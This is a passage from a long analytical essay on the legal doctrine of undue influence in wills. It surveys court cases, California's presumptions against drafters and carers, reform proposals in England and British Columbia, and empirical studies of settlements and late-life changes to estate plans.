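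The relatives did have some evidence against Weiss. The office earned no fees in ten years, and on his advice Kaufmann lost $120,000 in a garage business run by Weiss's brother. Weiss also falsely told Kaufmann's aunt that he hadn't known about the letter. The New York Court of Appeals upheld the result in *In re the Probate of the Will of Kaufmann* (1965) because Kaufmann was "pliable" and had long been subservient to Weiss. But the two men had lived together for ten years, and from 1953 onwards Kaufmann had made a series of wills that provided for Weiss in much the same way. Few courts would strike down a will in favour of a wife of ten years because she had given her husband bad financial advice. The result now looks like a false positive. The estate was still before the courts in late 1968.

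*In re Will of Moses*, which the Mississippi Supreme Court decided in 1969, is a harder case. Fannie Moses had outlived three husbands and was in a relationship with Clarence Holland, who was fifteen years younger and had also been her lawyer. She was in poor health and drank heavily. In 1964 she had a lawyer with no connection to Holland draw up a will that left Holland nearly everything. There was no evidence that Holland took part in making it. A divided court presumed undue influence because Holland had been both her lawyer and her lover. It held that the independent lawyer's involvement did not rebut the presumption, because he had written down what she wanted without giving her any real advice.

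The presumption was reasonable, since people rely on their lawyers and Holland stood to gain a great deal. The demand for real advice is more troubling, because an adviser could have met it only by asking Moses whether it was wise to leave her money to Holland, and she was entitled to reply that it was none of his business. The English judges gave much more weight to Anna Rea's solicitor, who also left the decision to her client but had seen her alone and kept detailed notes. Independent advice might not settle the matter unless the adviser asks about the relationship and records the answers.

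Church Law & Tax's *Court Ruled Elderly Widow Was Not the Victim of "Undue Influence"* describes *In re Estate of Overton*, a 1988 Minnesota case in which the court upheld a widow's revised will. She had originally left most of her money to the Salvation Army and another church agency. In her mid-nineties she became close to a physician, in what she saw as a romance, and changed her will to leave everything to a medical foundation. The two charities sued. The judges agreed that the physician had influenced her, but they saw no evidence that he had actively helped to prepare the will, and they described her as "unusually alert, active and strong-willed".

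The decision seems sound, but it may have been easier to reach because no relatives were involved. Leslie lists *Overton* among disputes over testators who had no legal heirs, so the judges only had to choose between good causes.

### Friends and other unexpected heirs

Rose Lakatosh was an older woman living alone in Pennsylvania when Roger Jacobs befriended her in 1988. Her only family contact was an occasional visit from her sister. Jacobs came at least once a day, drove her to appointments and helped around the house. A few months after they met, she gave him power of attorney. She also made a new will leaving him all but $1,000 of her $268,000 estate. The lawyer who drew up the will was Jacobs's second cousin. The lawyer taped the signing, and on the tape Lakatosh seemed easily distracted and claimed that her nephew was trying to kill her.

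Jacobs then used the power of attorney to transfer more than $128,000 to himself and a girlfriend whom Lakatosh didn't know. By 1990 Lakatosh was living in filth, with her taxes and sewer bills unpaid, and that June she revoked the power of attorney. She died in 1993, and the court refused to uphold the will.

This suspicion was well founded. The strongest evidence against Jacobs was what he did with her money while she was alive and needed it, since an honest friend might also have visited every day, driven her around and ended up in her will. Someone comparing her bank statements with her unpaid bills in 1989 or 1990 could have noticed the problem without judging the friendship.

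Mary Lea Reid's case is superficially similar. She was a 78-year-old widow in Mississippi when Michael Cupit, 24, came to look at her historic house. They became close, and she adopted him, signed the house over to him and made a will in his favour. The state's supreme court cancelled all three in 2002, finding that he had followed a long-term plan to get her property. It pointed to evidence that he had tried to keep relatives and old friends away from her.

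Spivack thinks this was a serious injustice. Friends testified that Reid had always wanted a child and was proud of Cupit. A lawyer met her without Cupit and talked her out of the adoption for a time, but she then asked for the deed instead. When asked under oath whether Cupit had unduly influenced her, she said the idea made her "fighting mad". The judges replied that the lawyer couldn't have known about earlier influence. That reasoning could be used to discount any independent advice.

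Spivack adds that even if Cupit had a plan, Reid may still have loved him and wanted him to have the house. That is a fair point if he planned to be good company. But if he drove her friends away so that nobody else could advise her, he did what Ruth's partner does in the second history. There is some evidence for both accounts, so it isn't clear that the court was wrong.

In a 1934 Georgia case that Sherman describes, a woman named Dosia wanted to found a home for elderly gentlewomen. When she found that her sick husband's will left it nothing, she told him that he would never live in peace with her until he changed it. He gave in. After she died, he twice amended his will to give the home more. The court struck down these later gifts too, on the ground that her domination of him had continued after her death. The first change is a clear example of giving in for the sake of peace. The later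 ones are more doubtful, because Dosia could no longer make his life miserable, and a widower may support his wife's cause because he misses her.

### Conversion and religious gifts

The leading English case on religious gifts is *Allcard v Skinner* (1887). Miss Allcard, who was in her thirties, joined an Anglican sisterhood whose members promised poverty and obedience and could not consult outsiders without permission from the superior, Miss Skinner. Allcard gave the sisterhood about £7,000. She left in 1879, became a Roman Catholic, and sued six years later for what remained of the money.

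The judges thought Skinner was honest and had put no pressure on Allcard beyond the ordinary rules of the sisterhood. They presumed undue influence anyway, because Allcard had given so much to someone she had promised to obey and had not been free to take advice. Lord Justice Lindley explained that the law protects people from being victimized by others, but not from their own folly. Allcard still lost, by two votes to one, because she had waited too long to sue.

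Allcard's later regret is weak evidence about the original gift, because she had changed her religion again by the time she sued, and people can regret gifts they made freely. Her delay is stronger evidence, since she spent six years outside the superior's control without trying to reclaim the gift. The court reached a reasonable compromise by treating a gift made under vows of obedience as suspect, but letting it stand once she had been free to reconsider.

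Sherman describes the case of Louis Hee, a bedridden man in Florida whom some Jehovah's Witnesses began visiting a few months before he died. One of them wrote a will leaving his whole estate to the group's parent organization, returned with two other members to get his signature, and sent the will away without leaving him a copy. The court set the will aside in 1971. The decision looks right, because Hee had never joined the faith and so no conversion could explain the gift.

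The case of Evelyn Maheras is more difficult. She was an alcoholic in Oklahoma whose health and home had deteriorated badly by the time she met the pastor and members of a Baptist church in 1980. Some of them cleaned her house regularly. She died in 1991, leaving the church most of her estate, and her nephew contested the will. The court found that the pastor had unduly influenced her, although he gained nothing personally. The lawyer and witnesses for her will all belonged to the church. Sherman counts this among the cases in which judges applied the rules correctly. Spivack, however, asks who could have had a better claim than the people who had looked after her, and points out that someone with so few friends would naturally turn to church members for a lawyer and witnesses.

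Sherman applies the ordinary test of undue influence to religious advisers. Influence can be undue even if the adviser believes what he says, wants only to save the testator's soul and is right about God's wishes. In *Carpenter v. Horace Mann Life Insurance* (1987), for example, a Catholic nurse in Arkansas began writing to a spiritual teacher whose followers believed that he could bring them misfortune from a distance. He sent her an astrological chart that marked July 1975 as a good time for new friendships, and urged her to leave her husband. She divorced that month, moved to the teacher's town and gave him about three-quarters of her earnings. Her will left him everything. Two psychologists thought that he was not deliberately a con artist, but that she was not free. The court found undue influence.

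Sherman also rejects two reasons that courts have given for being lenient with churches. In *In re Cotcher's Estate* (1936), Michigan judges discounted a priest's appeals for money because he had made them to the whole congregation. Sherman replies that a sermon can overpower one listener and leave the rest unmoved. Other judges have worried about freedom of religion, but in 1989 a federal appeals court held that it did not protect a group called The Bible Speaks from a donor's claim of undue influence. The group's members had told her that one of her gifts had cured somebody's migraines, knowing that the headaches had continued, and that demons controlled her family and her husband's.

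In the cases that Sherman collects, established churches generally win, while new or unconventional religions generally lose. He suspects that judges are too easy on the established ones. Exceptions include the Baptist pastor in *Maheras* and a Catholic priest in New Jersey in 1891, who both lost. Another possible explanation for the pattern is that established churches receive many gifts from lifelong members, who have less contact with their clergy than a recent convert has with a small group.

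Sherman proposes treating every relationship with a spiritual adviser as confidential, whatever the religion. A relative would then need to show only a suspicious circumstance to raise a presumption of undue influence, and the church would have to produce evidence that the gift was the testator's own wish. Judges would no longer need to ask whether a religion seems sensible. In Ruth's first history, the church could cite her childhood faith and the leaking roof. But it would have little evidence for a convert who had no such background and had told nobody else why she was giving.

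### The charge that courts protect families

Leslie argues that many courts care as much about a testator's duty to her family as about what she wanted, and use the doctrine of undue influence to enforce that duty. In *Estate of Rechtzigel* (1986), a Minnesota father left everything to his daughter, although his two previous wills had divided his estate equally between her and her brother. His nurse said he was confused on the day he signed, and a conservator was already managing his affairs. The daughter hired the lawyer and practically dictated the main clause. The court upheld the will, reasoning that the son had once bought a farm from his father at a low price, so the two children had received roughly equal amounts from him.

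In *Gaines v. Frawley* (1987), a Texas woman had left everything to the man she had lived with for five years. There was no evidence that he had chosen her lawyer or tried to shape the will, and she saw her sons often. The sons still won their challenge to the will, and the appeal judges dwelt on the man's unpleasant character and seven marriages.

Leslie suggests that judges who cared only about manipulation would have worried more about the daughter than about the boyfriend. The contrast between the two cases is less conclusive than it seems. The sons testified that their mother was afraid of the boyfriend's temper, which is evidence of possible coercion. Both appeal courts were also reviewing earlier decisions, by a probate court in Minnesota and a jury in Texas, and both upheld them. Leslie also counted outcomes across 160 rulings and found that wills favouring non-relatives failed about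 twice as often as wills that chose between equally close relatives.

Other critics go further. Spivack reports that the legal scholar Ray Madoff sees the doctrine as a way to keep wealth in families, and that Sherman wrote in 1981 about its use against gay testators. Spivack wants to abolish it. Part of her argument is that other people shape everyone's wishes, so no testator has wishes free of all influence for judges to find. She would accept Jacobs inheriting from Lakatosh if that were the result of abolition, though she thinks other rules could have defeated that will. She also notes that the doctrine didn't protect Lakatosh while Jacobs was taking her money.

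The psychological argument has the same answer as Frankfurt's point that everybody's values have outside causes, which is that only some of those causes are harmless. Abolition would also leave Ruth without a remedy in her second history, because the rules on capacity, fraud and duress don't cover it.

The doctrine's defenders give two further reasons for keeping it. Sherman points out that American states once limited gifts to charity by will, partly because people feared that churches would exploit the dying. Legislators repealed the last of these limits between 1976 and 1998, believing that the rules on undue influence would catch the real abuses. Mary Louise Fellows, as Leslie describes her view, argues that most people want their close family to inherit. Since nobody can be certain what a particular dead person wanted, she says, courts will be right more often if they presume that person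 wanted the same.

Fellows's argument depends on a base rate that may well hold for testators in general. But people who want to leave conventional bequests seldom need a court to protect their choice. Courts applying her presumption would make mistakes mainly about people who meant to do something unusual, such as Kaufmann. The *Restatement*, an influential summary of American law, now treats a partner in a domestic partnership or civil union as just as natural an heir as a spouse, which would help a man like Kaufmann today. Spivack replies that this does nothing for people whose attachments are still unpopular, such as a widow of 78 who dotes on a man of 24.

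The critics argue persuasively that disapproval has affected some judgments, most clearly in *Kaufmann*. But they have not shown that the doctrine only enforces disapproval, since Lakatosh and Hee needed protection whatever anyone thought of their families. Judges seem most reliable when they can point to something the influencer did, such as emptying an account or writing the will himself, and less reliable when their main evidence is that a bequest seems unnatural.

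### What case reports leave out

These judgments are a poor sample of late-life changes of mind. Courts generally don't strike down a will that nobody contests, so the reports omit manipulators whose victims have no relatives, or whose victims' relatives never find out. They also omit converts whose children accept their decision. Many disputes end in a settlement, and Spivack notes that disappointed relatives can force one by threatening to sue. When Seward Johnson, an heir to the Johnson & Johnson fortune, left most of his estate to his third wife, witnesses described her screaming at him for hours, while a psychiatrist testified that the screaming did not bother him. The family settled before the jury reached a verdict.

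Published judgments also include only some of the facts. In *Christensen v. Britton* (Montana, 1989), the majority described a grieving widower whom fortune hunters had forced out of his home of thirty years. The dissenting judge wrote that the widower had bought another house to move into, and had given his property away so that his children couldn't fight over his will.

The court cancelled that man's gifts even though he was still alive at the trial and did not say that anyone had coerced him. Disputes over wills usually lack even that much evidence, because the testator has died.

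Later events don't show whether a court was right, so nobody can use these cases to count false positives or missed manipulation. Anyone who calls *Kaufmann* a false positive is making the same kind of judgment as the jurors, but without having seen Weiss give evidence.

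## Laws that presume manipulation, and what court files show of their effects

Some legislatures have tried to make these disputes depend less on how a judge sees the people involved. They list certain kinds of beneficiary, such as the lawyer who drew up the will or a hired carer, and require courts to presume undue influence when one of them inherits. California has gone further than most places and has rewritten its list several times. Its courts must also approve most settlements of inheritance disputes, so their files give some idea of the effects of such laws.

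### From lawyers to carers

In 1992 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that James Gunderson, a lawyer with an office inside a gated retirement community, had written himself into many of his clients' wills. *The Uneasy Case for California's "Care Custodian" Statute* (Horton, 2008) reports that he received $3.5 million from a blind and deaf 98-year-old man and $250,000 from a woman whom he had described to a court as unable to pay her bills or manage her assets.

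California responded in 1993 with a law that presumed wrongdoing when a document made a gift to the person who had drafted it, or to that person's family, law partners or employees. To keep the gift, the beneficiary had to show by clear and convincing evidence that nobody had obtained it improperly. That standard requires a claim to be highly probable, not just more likely than not, and the beneficiary's own testimony was not enough to meet it. If he failed, he had to pay the challenger's legal fees.

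Horton points out that California judges already presumed undue influence in these cases, so the law changed little for lawyers. The presumption is also easy to defend because it depends on something the lawyer did, and a client who really wants to leave him money can ask a different lawyer to write the will.

In 1997 the legislature extended the presumption to any "care custodian" of a "dependent adult". Estate lawyers had asked for the change because they worried about nurses hired to look after people with dementia at home. But the legislature borrowed its definitions from the state's elder abuse law, which used "care custodian" to determine who had to report abuse. The term covered anyone who provided health or social services to an older person, and the list included fire departments and animal control agencies. A dependent adult could be anyone over 64 whose physical or mental abilities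 had declined with age. Broad definitions suit a duty to report because a report only starts an inquiry, but in the inheritance law they made a gift invalid unless the beneficiary could justify it.

Courts soon had to decide whether the law applied to friends who gave care. Delores Davidson had known Stephen Gungl and his partner since the 1960s and called them "her boys". As she grew frail, they shopped, cooked and banked for her. She left nearly everything to Gungl rather than to a cousin who saw her a few times a year. An appeal court upheld the gift in 2003, partly because it thought the law was aimed at professional carers. Gungl had written himself 24 cheques labelled as salary or wages, but the judges believed his explanation that they covered his expenses.

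A year later another court applied the same exception, which had covered a friendship of thirty years, to Ann Netcharu, who had known Kathryn McDowell for about six months. During that time Netcharu brought McDowell meals and washed her, and she took her to three lawyers before finding one who would draft a will.

Judges had been stricter in 2002 with C. J. Thompson, a volunteer ombudsman who spoke up for people in care homes. He met Laverne Shinkle, 77, at a nursing facility. Although the rules forbade him to befriend patients, he ran errands for her, balanced her chequebook and kept visiting after she moved home. When she said she wanted to leave him her property, he arranged for her to see an estate planner. The court struck down the gift because he had won her trust and learned about her finances through his position. His breach of the rules is a better reason for suspicion than his kindness.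 But Shinkle was lonely, and her nearest relative was a cousin she hadn't seen for forty years, so she might well have wanted him to inherit.

### *Bernard v. Foley*

In *Bernard v. Foley* (2006), the Supreme Court of California abolished the exception for friends. Carmel Bosco, a childless widow of 97, spent her last two months in the home of her longtime friends James Foley and Ann Erman. They bathed her, dressed her wounds and gave her morphine, and Foley handled her money. Three days before she died, Bosco amended her trust, which worked much like a will, to leave them most of her $448,000 estate. No earlier version had left them anything.

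Foley argued that he and Erman had simply been kind to a friend. The majority replied that the statute covered anyone who provided health services, and that the legislature had exempted relatives and cohabitants but not friends. They accepted that the result would sometimes be unfair. Foley also warned that people might refuse to nurse a friend for fear of losing a legacy, and the judges answered that anyone who refused for that reason must have had designs on the estate. In that answer, the judges overlooked the people who provide the care anyway and then lose the gift, and the dead friend whose wishes are not carried out.

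Chief Justice George agreed with the result but gave more of the facts. Bosco had amended her trust four times in under four months. She had moved in at Erman's repeated urging, and Foley then sold her house. Under the last amendment, a sister with Alzheimer's disease lost her right to support from a third of the trust. Foley testified that someone had told Bosco the sister's husband would provide for his wife, but the husband denied that conversation. Bosco's lawyer never told her that her friends would receive most of the estate. These facts are much better evidence of manipulation than the nursing was, and the relatives could have relied on them in an ordinary claim of undue influence.

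George still thought the law was too hard on friends who provide unpaid care for a long time. He suggested presuming undue influence by an unpaid carer only if the gift came within a year of the start of the care or within a year of the death. Three dissenting justices would have exempted unpaid friends from the presumption.

### What the Commission proposed and what became law

The legislature asked the California Law Revision Commission to review the statute. In 2008 the Commission endorsed the idea of a presumption but concluded that this one covered too many people. Any carer, whether an employee or an unpaid friend, has the opportunity to exert pressure, and the patient may be too dependent to resist it. But the Commission thought that a large gift looks unnatural when it goes to an employee and not when it goes to a devoted friend, so it proposed to limit the presumption to people who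 provide care for a living.

It also objected that the law treated an 80-year-old with early dementia and a 20-year-old with a spinal injury alike. It noted that the statutory presumption was easier to trigger than the older judge-made one but harder to rebut, though one would expect the reverse.

The California Law Revision Commission records that the legislature enacted its recommendation in 2010. The current text of the statute, in Public.Law's *Probate Code section 21380* and *Probate Code section 21362*, differs from the proposal in several ways.

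| Question | Commission's proposal (2008) | Current statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a carer? | Only people who provide care for pay, as a job | Paid carers, and unpaid ones unless they had a personal relationship with the patient at least 90 days before the care began, at least six months before the death and before any admission to hospice care |
| When must the person have signed the document? | While the care was going on | While the care was going on, or within 90 days before or after |
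| How strong must the carer's evidence be? | More likely than not | Clear and convincing |
| Can the person who drafted the document rebut the presumption? | Yes | No |

The California legislature narrowed the definition of dependence. Estate lawyers told the California Law Revision Commission in 2026 that the definition now used for inheritance requires much more impairment than those in other state codes.

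The rule for unpaid carers has a strange result because it depends on how long the friendship had lasted, whereas Chief Justice George wanted it to depend on when the gift was made. If Foley and Erman were unpaid, as they said, they would probably escape the presumption today because they had known Bosco for years, even though George thought the legislature had been right to worry about people like them and his test would have covered them. But a neighbour who gets to know a dying woman by nursing her without pay comes under the presumption, however fond of each other they become.

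The high standard of proof also affects honest carers. If a judge thinks each of ten gifts is 60% likely to be genuine, none of the carers has clear and convincing evidence, so all ten gifts fail. If the judge's estimates are accurate, about six of the ten donors wanted the carer to have the money. Under the Commission's standard, all ten gifts would have stood, including about four that resulted from manipulation.

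Rules about wills could not have helped Delores Davidson while she was alive. When her cousin's family learned that she had favoured Gungl, they complained to the police, adult protective services and her neighbours, and asked a court to appoint a conservator to take charge of her affairs. The public guardian took over. Davidson lost her house and died in a nursing home, and the courts did not confirm that Gungl's affection for her was genuine until after her death. She was declining and may have needed a nursing home in any case. But according to California Courts (2024), probate judges increasingly deal with conservatorship petitions that allege undue influence is under way or imminent. In such cases, a mistaken finding of undue influence can lead to a living person losing her home.

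### Why the law suspects carers and exempts relatives

The Commission cited a 1998 national study in which relatives had committed over 85% of confirmed financial abuse of older people, in-home service providers 1.7%, and in-patient service providers 4.1%. The statute nevertheless exempts relatives. The Commission reasoned that relatives are also the people testators are most likely to want to leave their property to.

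This is a reasonable argument about base rates. A court needs to know what share of gifts to relatives result from manipulation, which is different from the share of manipulators who are relatives. Because many ordinary wills favour a spouse or children, a presumption against relatives would cast doubt on many genuine choices for each manipulated one it caught.

The same figures don't show that hired carers deserve more suspicion. Relatives committed about fifty times as much of the confirmed abuse as in-home carers did. So the average carer was a greater risk than the average relative only if relatives with access to an older person's money outnumbered such carers by more than fifty to one. They may have in 1998, but the Commission gave no count. The study also covered financial abuse in general, not only pressure over wills.

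The remaining argument for the rule is that a large gift to an employee is unnatural. Horton doubts this because carers do intimate and useful work for little pay, which he puts at an average of $20,283 a year in California. Someone whose children live far away may spend more time with her carer than with anyone else, and may reasonably feel that she owes the carer more than wages. Horton would have dropped the special rule and left such gifts to the ordinary law of undue influence, under which a judge looks at what happened between the two people.

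### Marrying a carer

Since the statute exempted spouses, a carer could avoid it by marrying the patient. After the comedian Richard Pryor died, one of his daughters argued that her stepmother could not use the exemption because the marriage itself resulted from fraud and undue influence. The appeal court found nothing in the statute to support her argument (FindLaw, *Estate of Richard Pryor*).

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 328* (2019) partly closed this gap. It applies to a carer who marries or moves in with a dependent adult during the period of care or within 90 days after it. If the dependent adult makes a gift or signs a will in the carer's favour less than six months into the marriage or cohabitation, the court presumes undue influence. California also normally gives a surviving spouse a share of the estate when the person who died had not updated a will made before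 the marriage. Under the bill, a carer whose spouse dies within six months of the wedding gets that share only by proving, to the same high standard, that the marriage did not result from fraud or undue influence.

The state's judges' association supported the bill, which took effect in January 2020, according to JD Supra. A second JD Supra article attributes its narrow scope to the need to respect people's right to marry. The six-month limit is a compromise. A fortune hunter can wait it out if the victim lives long enough, and it also covers couples who marry because one of them is dying. A new widow may have little evidence of why her husband proposed beyond what he said to her.

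Ruth would fall outside these rules in both of her histories. She doesn't depend on a carer, and the statute exempts gifts to tax-exempt charities, which would normally include her church, and to a partner who has lived with her for a substantial time. Her son would therefore have to rely on the ordinary presumption of undue influence.

### Protecting a genuine choice in advance

A Californian who wants to leave money to her carer can remove the statutory presumption while she is alive. An independent lawyer discusses the gift with her and tries to find out whether it results from fraud or undue influence. If satisfied that it doesn't, the lawyer signs a certificate of independent review. The majority in *Bernard v. Foley* thought this procedure answered most worries about unfairness to friends.

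A hurried conversation before a lawyer signs the certificate may not be enough. *Estate of Winans* (Margulies, 2010) describes a man in his nineties with dementia who lived in a six-bed care home and owned property worth over $4 million. About a month before he died, he made a will leaving a house to the home's owner, Elizabeth Timar. His lawyer asked whether anyone had pressed him or made promises, told him he didn't have to go through with it, and signed the certificate. They talked for one to five minutes, with other people in the room. The will also named the lawyer as executor, which could have earned the lawyer a substantial fee.

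The trial judge dismissed the relatives' challenge without a trial, but the appeal court revived it. Margulies explained that the lawyer must make sure the testator understands what he is giving, who will receive it and which relatives will be left out. The lawyer must also check that the testator doesn't feel obliged to give, which may mean reminding him that he has already paid for his care. Winans's lawyer had met him about six times and thought he was sincerely grateful to Timar. But the lawyer didn't know about two recent wills, so he couldn't ask why Winans now wanted to include a half-brother he had earlier cut out.

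Public.Law's *Probate Code section 21384*, the current rule, requires the lawyer to meet the person without any heir or beneficiary present and to discuss how the gift affects the people named in an earlier will. Ruth's assistant could arrange this meeting in an afternoon. It would help a woman who knows she is under pressure and wants a chance to say so, but it would help less if her partner has spent a year persuading her, because she may sincerely tell the lawyer that the gift is her own idea. The lawyer's certificate removes only the statutory presumption, so relatives can still bring an ordinary claim of undue influence.

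A few American states, beginning with North Dakota, Ohio and Arkansas in the late 1970s, let people ask a court to declare their will valid before they die. The testator notifies her heirs and the people named in the will, and a judge hears their objections. If the judge approves the will, they generally can't contest it after her death. The advantage is that the judge can question the testator herself.

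The procedure forces the testator to reveal her plans. A mother who wants to leave a son out of her will must tell him so, and he must then decide whether to fight her in court. Anna Rea, whose sons learned of her will only after she died, might have hated such a hearing. The procedure can also protect a manipulator. If he has isolated the testator so thoroughly that she defends the will in court, the judgment may bar evidence that comes to light later.

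### Deathbed gifts, British Columbia and England

The old American limits on gifts to charity did not let judges weigh the facts. Pennsylvania invalidated charitable gifts in a will if the testator died within thirty days of signing it. The state's supreme court struck down that law in 1974, in *Estate of Cavill*. It noted that the law would cancel the gift of a healthy person who died in an accident on the twenty-ninth day but allow the gift of a terminally ill person who lived until the thirty-first. In 1990 the Florida Supreme Court rejected a six-month version in *Shriners Hospitals v. Zrillic*, partly because the state constitution protected the right to leave property by will. Elsewhere, legislators repealed the limits.

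A short time between a gift and a death is weak evidence of manipulation, because people also put their affairs in order when they know they are dying. California's time limits are somewhat arbitrary too, but they only shift the burden of proof, so the carer can still win.

British Columbia shifted the burden more broadly in 2014, through its Wills, Estates and Succession Act. Once a challenger shows that someone was in a position where the potential for dependence or domination existed, whoever defends the will must prove that this person did not exercise undue influence. The challenger doesn't need to show suspicious circumstances, and the act doesn't exempt relatives. Anna Rea relied on her daughter Rita for daily care, so under this act Rita would probably have carried the burden of proof from the start. She might still have won with the evidence of the solicitor and the doctor, but a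 daughter defending a homemade will would have had much less to support her case.

In May 2025 the Law Commission proposed a milder rule for England and Wales. A judge with reasonable grounds to suspect undue influence could infer it but wouldn't have to, whereas the usual American presumption requires a finding of undue influence unless the other side rebuts the presumption.

The Commission mainly argues that coercion happens in private and often comes from someone close to the testator. After the death, the beneficiary may be the only living person who knows what happened. It seems fair to expect an explanation from the person who can give one, particularly as English courts already expect it from someone who received a large gift during the giver's lifetime. The present rule also makes it hard to act for someone whom a manipulator has cut off from every potential witness.

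The argument against the reform is that suspicion is easy to arouse. The trial judge in *Rea v Rea* had eight reasons for suspicion, and the Court of Appeal found an innocent explanation for each. An honest carer would often struggle to prove that no manipulation took place during years of private conversation. Some would pay to settle instead, so the reform could affect many families whose disputes never reach a judge.

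The proposal seems worth adopting if judges require evidence of suspicious conduct, such as keeping visitors away or hiding the will from its maker's usual solicitor. It would be risky if they treated frailty, dependence and an unexpected heir as enough. As of late November 2026, challengers still had to prove coercion under the old rule.

The Law Commission also wants to end the rule that marriage automatically cancels an earlier will, because it fears the rule encourages people to marry to inherit. This reform avoids some of the difficulty in California's approach because it would remove part of the reward for a predatory marriage without requiring anyone to decide whether a particular couple were in love. Couples who marry for love would need to remember to write new wills.

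### What happened in 175 cases

Horton and his co-author Reid Weisbord told the ACTEC Foundation that they went through 6,817 probate and trust matters to see what California's newer laws had done in practice. They found 175 trial-level cases of undue influence, about one matter in 39. In 100 of these, the challenger used at least one of the newer laws. Some relied on the special presumptions against drafters and carers. Others brought a civil claim for elder abuse, or asked for the double damages and legal fees that California has allowed since 2013 when someone exerts undue influence in bad faith.

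The files came from Alameda and San Francisco counties, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal where law professors discuss recent scholarship. Of the 175 cases, 121 settled, nine reached a verdict, and 45 ended in neither a settlement nor a verdict. Judges without juries decided eight of the nine verdicts, all in favor of the accused person, and the challenger won the ninth. No challenger obtained the double damages or other enhanced remedies.

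Challengers did far better in an older count. Horton cites a 1953 study in which California juries threw out 77% of contested legacies, and appeal courts reversed half of those verdicts for lack of evidence. The state abolished jury trials in will contests in 1988. The two counts are weak evidence that juries saw manipulation too often or that judges now miss it. Trials are an unusual selection of cases, since both sides have refused to settle, and eight trials is a small sample. Even if a challenger had a one-in-four chance of winning each trial, eight straight losses would happen about one time in ten.

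In the 57 settlements whose terms Horton and Weisbord could read, challengers who used only the traditional law received an average of 31.5% of what a complete victory would have brought. Those who also used the newer laws received an average of 51.9%, and the difference was statistically significant.

The newer laws do seem to help challengers, and the *Jotwell* reviewer took this to mean that they are working. But helping challengers is good only if those who benefit have justified complaints. The comparison may also exaggerate the laws' effect, because challengers can use the special presumptions only against certain people, such as a carer or the person who drafted the will, and claims against them may have been stronger to begin with.

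In 2013 the State Bar's estate lawyers opposed double damages because they expected family disputes to become harder to settle. Most cases in the study (about 69%) settled, but without a comparable figure from before the change, it is unclear whether the lawyers were right.

Horton and Weisbord also tested the criticism that the doctrine protects families. Challengers from the testator's family did no better than other challengers. In four cases, the challenger even accused a spouse of entering a sham marriage. Two of those couples had married secretly, and in a third case the property owner died less than a week after the wedding. In the fourth, adult protective services found two days after the wedding that the owner lacked mental capacity.

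This result conflicts with Leslie's count of rulings, in which wills favouring non-relatives did much worse. But the two samples are very different, since Leslie counted rulings and most of the Californian cases ended without one. California's judges also have a history of tolerating unusual heirs. In *Estate of Sarabia* (1990), an opera singer had left his estate to his agent and companion, and his brother objected. The court asked which of the two men the singer had been closer to, and upheld the will. The reviewer's claim that the new study statistically disproves the older criticism is too strong. There were so few verdicts and readable settlements that a moderate bias could have gone undetected, and results from two counties around San Francisco Bay may not hold in Oklahoma or Mississippi.

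Horton, Weisbord and Ryan (2026), in *Trust Litigation*, provide newer evidence relevant to the fear that presumptions attract groundless lawsuits. They identified 640 contested trust petitions that came before San Francisco's superior court between 2014 and 2020. Few petitioners settled quickly or for a small fraction of their claim, which suggests that not many were trying to extort money. About three-quarters of the disputes arose from how someone had managed the trust after its maker's death, so most of this evidence doesn't concern undue influence. Many cases pitted siblings against each other and seemed to stem as much from family history as from the legal merits. Clauses that disinherit anyone who sues played almost no part, while mediation arranged by the court reliably produced settlements.

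### What a settlement hides

A settlement usually splits the money without deciding whether anyone manipulated the testator. A settlement for half gives the beneficiary the wrong amount either way, because he should have kept all of the gift if it was genuine and none of it if it resulted from manipulation.

The settlement amount doesn't show which mistake occurred, because it depends on what each side expects from a trial. Suppose a challenger has probability p of winning V at trial, and a trial would cost each side c. If both sides care only about the average outcome, the challenger should accept any offer above pV − c, and the beneficiary should be willing to pay up to pV + c.

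Suppose a carer has inherited $400,000 from a patient with one surviving nephew. A trial would cost each side $80,000, and both think the nephew has a one-in-four chance of winning. He should accept anything over $20,000 to settle, and the carer should pay up to $180,000. If they settle at the midpoint, the nephew gets $100,000, or 25% of the estate.

Now suppose a new presumption raises the nephew's chance to one in two and makes the carer pay his legal costs if she loses. The nephew should hold out for at least $160,000, and the carer should be willing to pay up to $320,000. The midpoint is $240,000, or 60%. The law has more than doubled his settlement, although the patient's reasons for the gift are the same.

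If the patient loved her carer and wanted her to have everything, the carer loses most of the gift without a judge finding that she did anything wrong, but if the carer bullied the patient into signing, she still keeps $160,000. Both cases would add the same 60% to the average.

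## How often older people change their faith, partners, family ties and wills

Court files cover only changes that someone contested. To judge how worrying a new partner or a rewritten will is, we also need to know how often older people in general make such changes. Suppose half of the people who haven't been manipulated show a certain marker. Even if every victim shows it too, it is only twice as common among victims, so finding it can at most double the odds of manipulation. A rare marker can be much stronger evidence, but only if victims show it far more often than other people do.

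Survey researchers count changes without checking whether people made them freely. Their figures include some people whom a partner or adviser manipulated and miss others, because a manipulator who answers an older person's phone can also turn interviewers away. If manipulation is uncommon, the figures should still be close to the rates among people who made up their own minds.

Some markers of manipulation are common in later life. James (2020), in *The Emerging Potential of Longitudinal Empirical Research in Estate Planning*, draws on the Health and Retirement Study, which has surveyed a large sample of older Americans every two years since 1992. In 2016, 13.2% of Americans over 50 were widowed and 18.3% were divorced or separated, so almost a third had a marital status that Herrmann and colleagues list as a marker. In the United Kingdom, 32% of women and 20% of men aged 60 to 85 lived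 alone, according to Hu and Coulter (2024), in *Living Apart Together and Older Adults' Mental Health in the United Kingdom*. Such common circumstances are weak evidence of manipulation. Recent changes can be more informative, though some of these are also common.

### Wills

In 2016, 46.3% of Americans over 50 had a will or trust, and 11.3% of those people said it included a charity. James's averages imply that about 9% of parents with a will or trust include a charity, compared with about 33% of childless people with one. A bequest from Ruth to her church would therefore be fairly unusual for a mother.

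People often add charitable gifts to their estate plans or drop them late in life. Among those who left money to charity when they died, 61% had told an interviewer at some point in their last five years that their plan contained no charitable gift. Of people aged 70 and over who said their plan included a charity, only 55% still said so ten years later. James compared seven ten-year periods, starting between 1993 and 2006, and the share who still said so was always between 51% and 61%.

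The interviewers asked only whether the plan included any charity. A woman who moved her whole bequest from cancer research to a new church would count as unchanged, and so would one who raised it from $500 to half her estate, so real turnover may be higher than measured. But some of the measured turnover may reflect confusion. Nearly 60% of people who reported a charitable gift in their last interview left nothing to charity. Some of those gifts may have depended on a spouse or child dying first, and some people changed their plans after the interview. Others may have misremembered what their will said.

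These changes seem to happen in ordinary circumstances. In an earlier analysis of the same survey, James found that people were more likely to add a charity when their wealth or health had improved, and more likely to drop one when their first grandchild was born or they had stopped donating.

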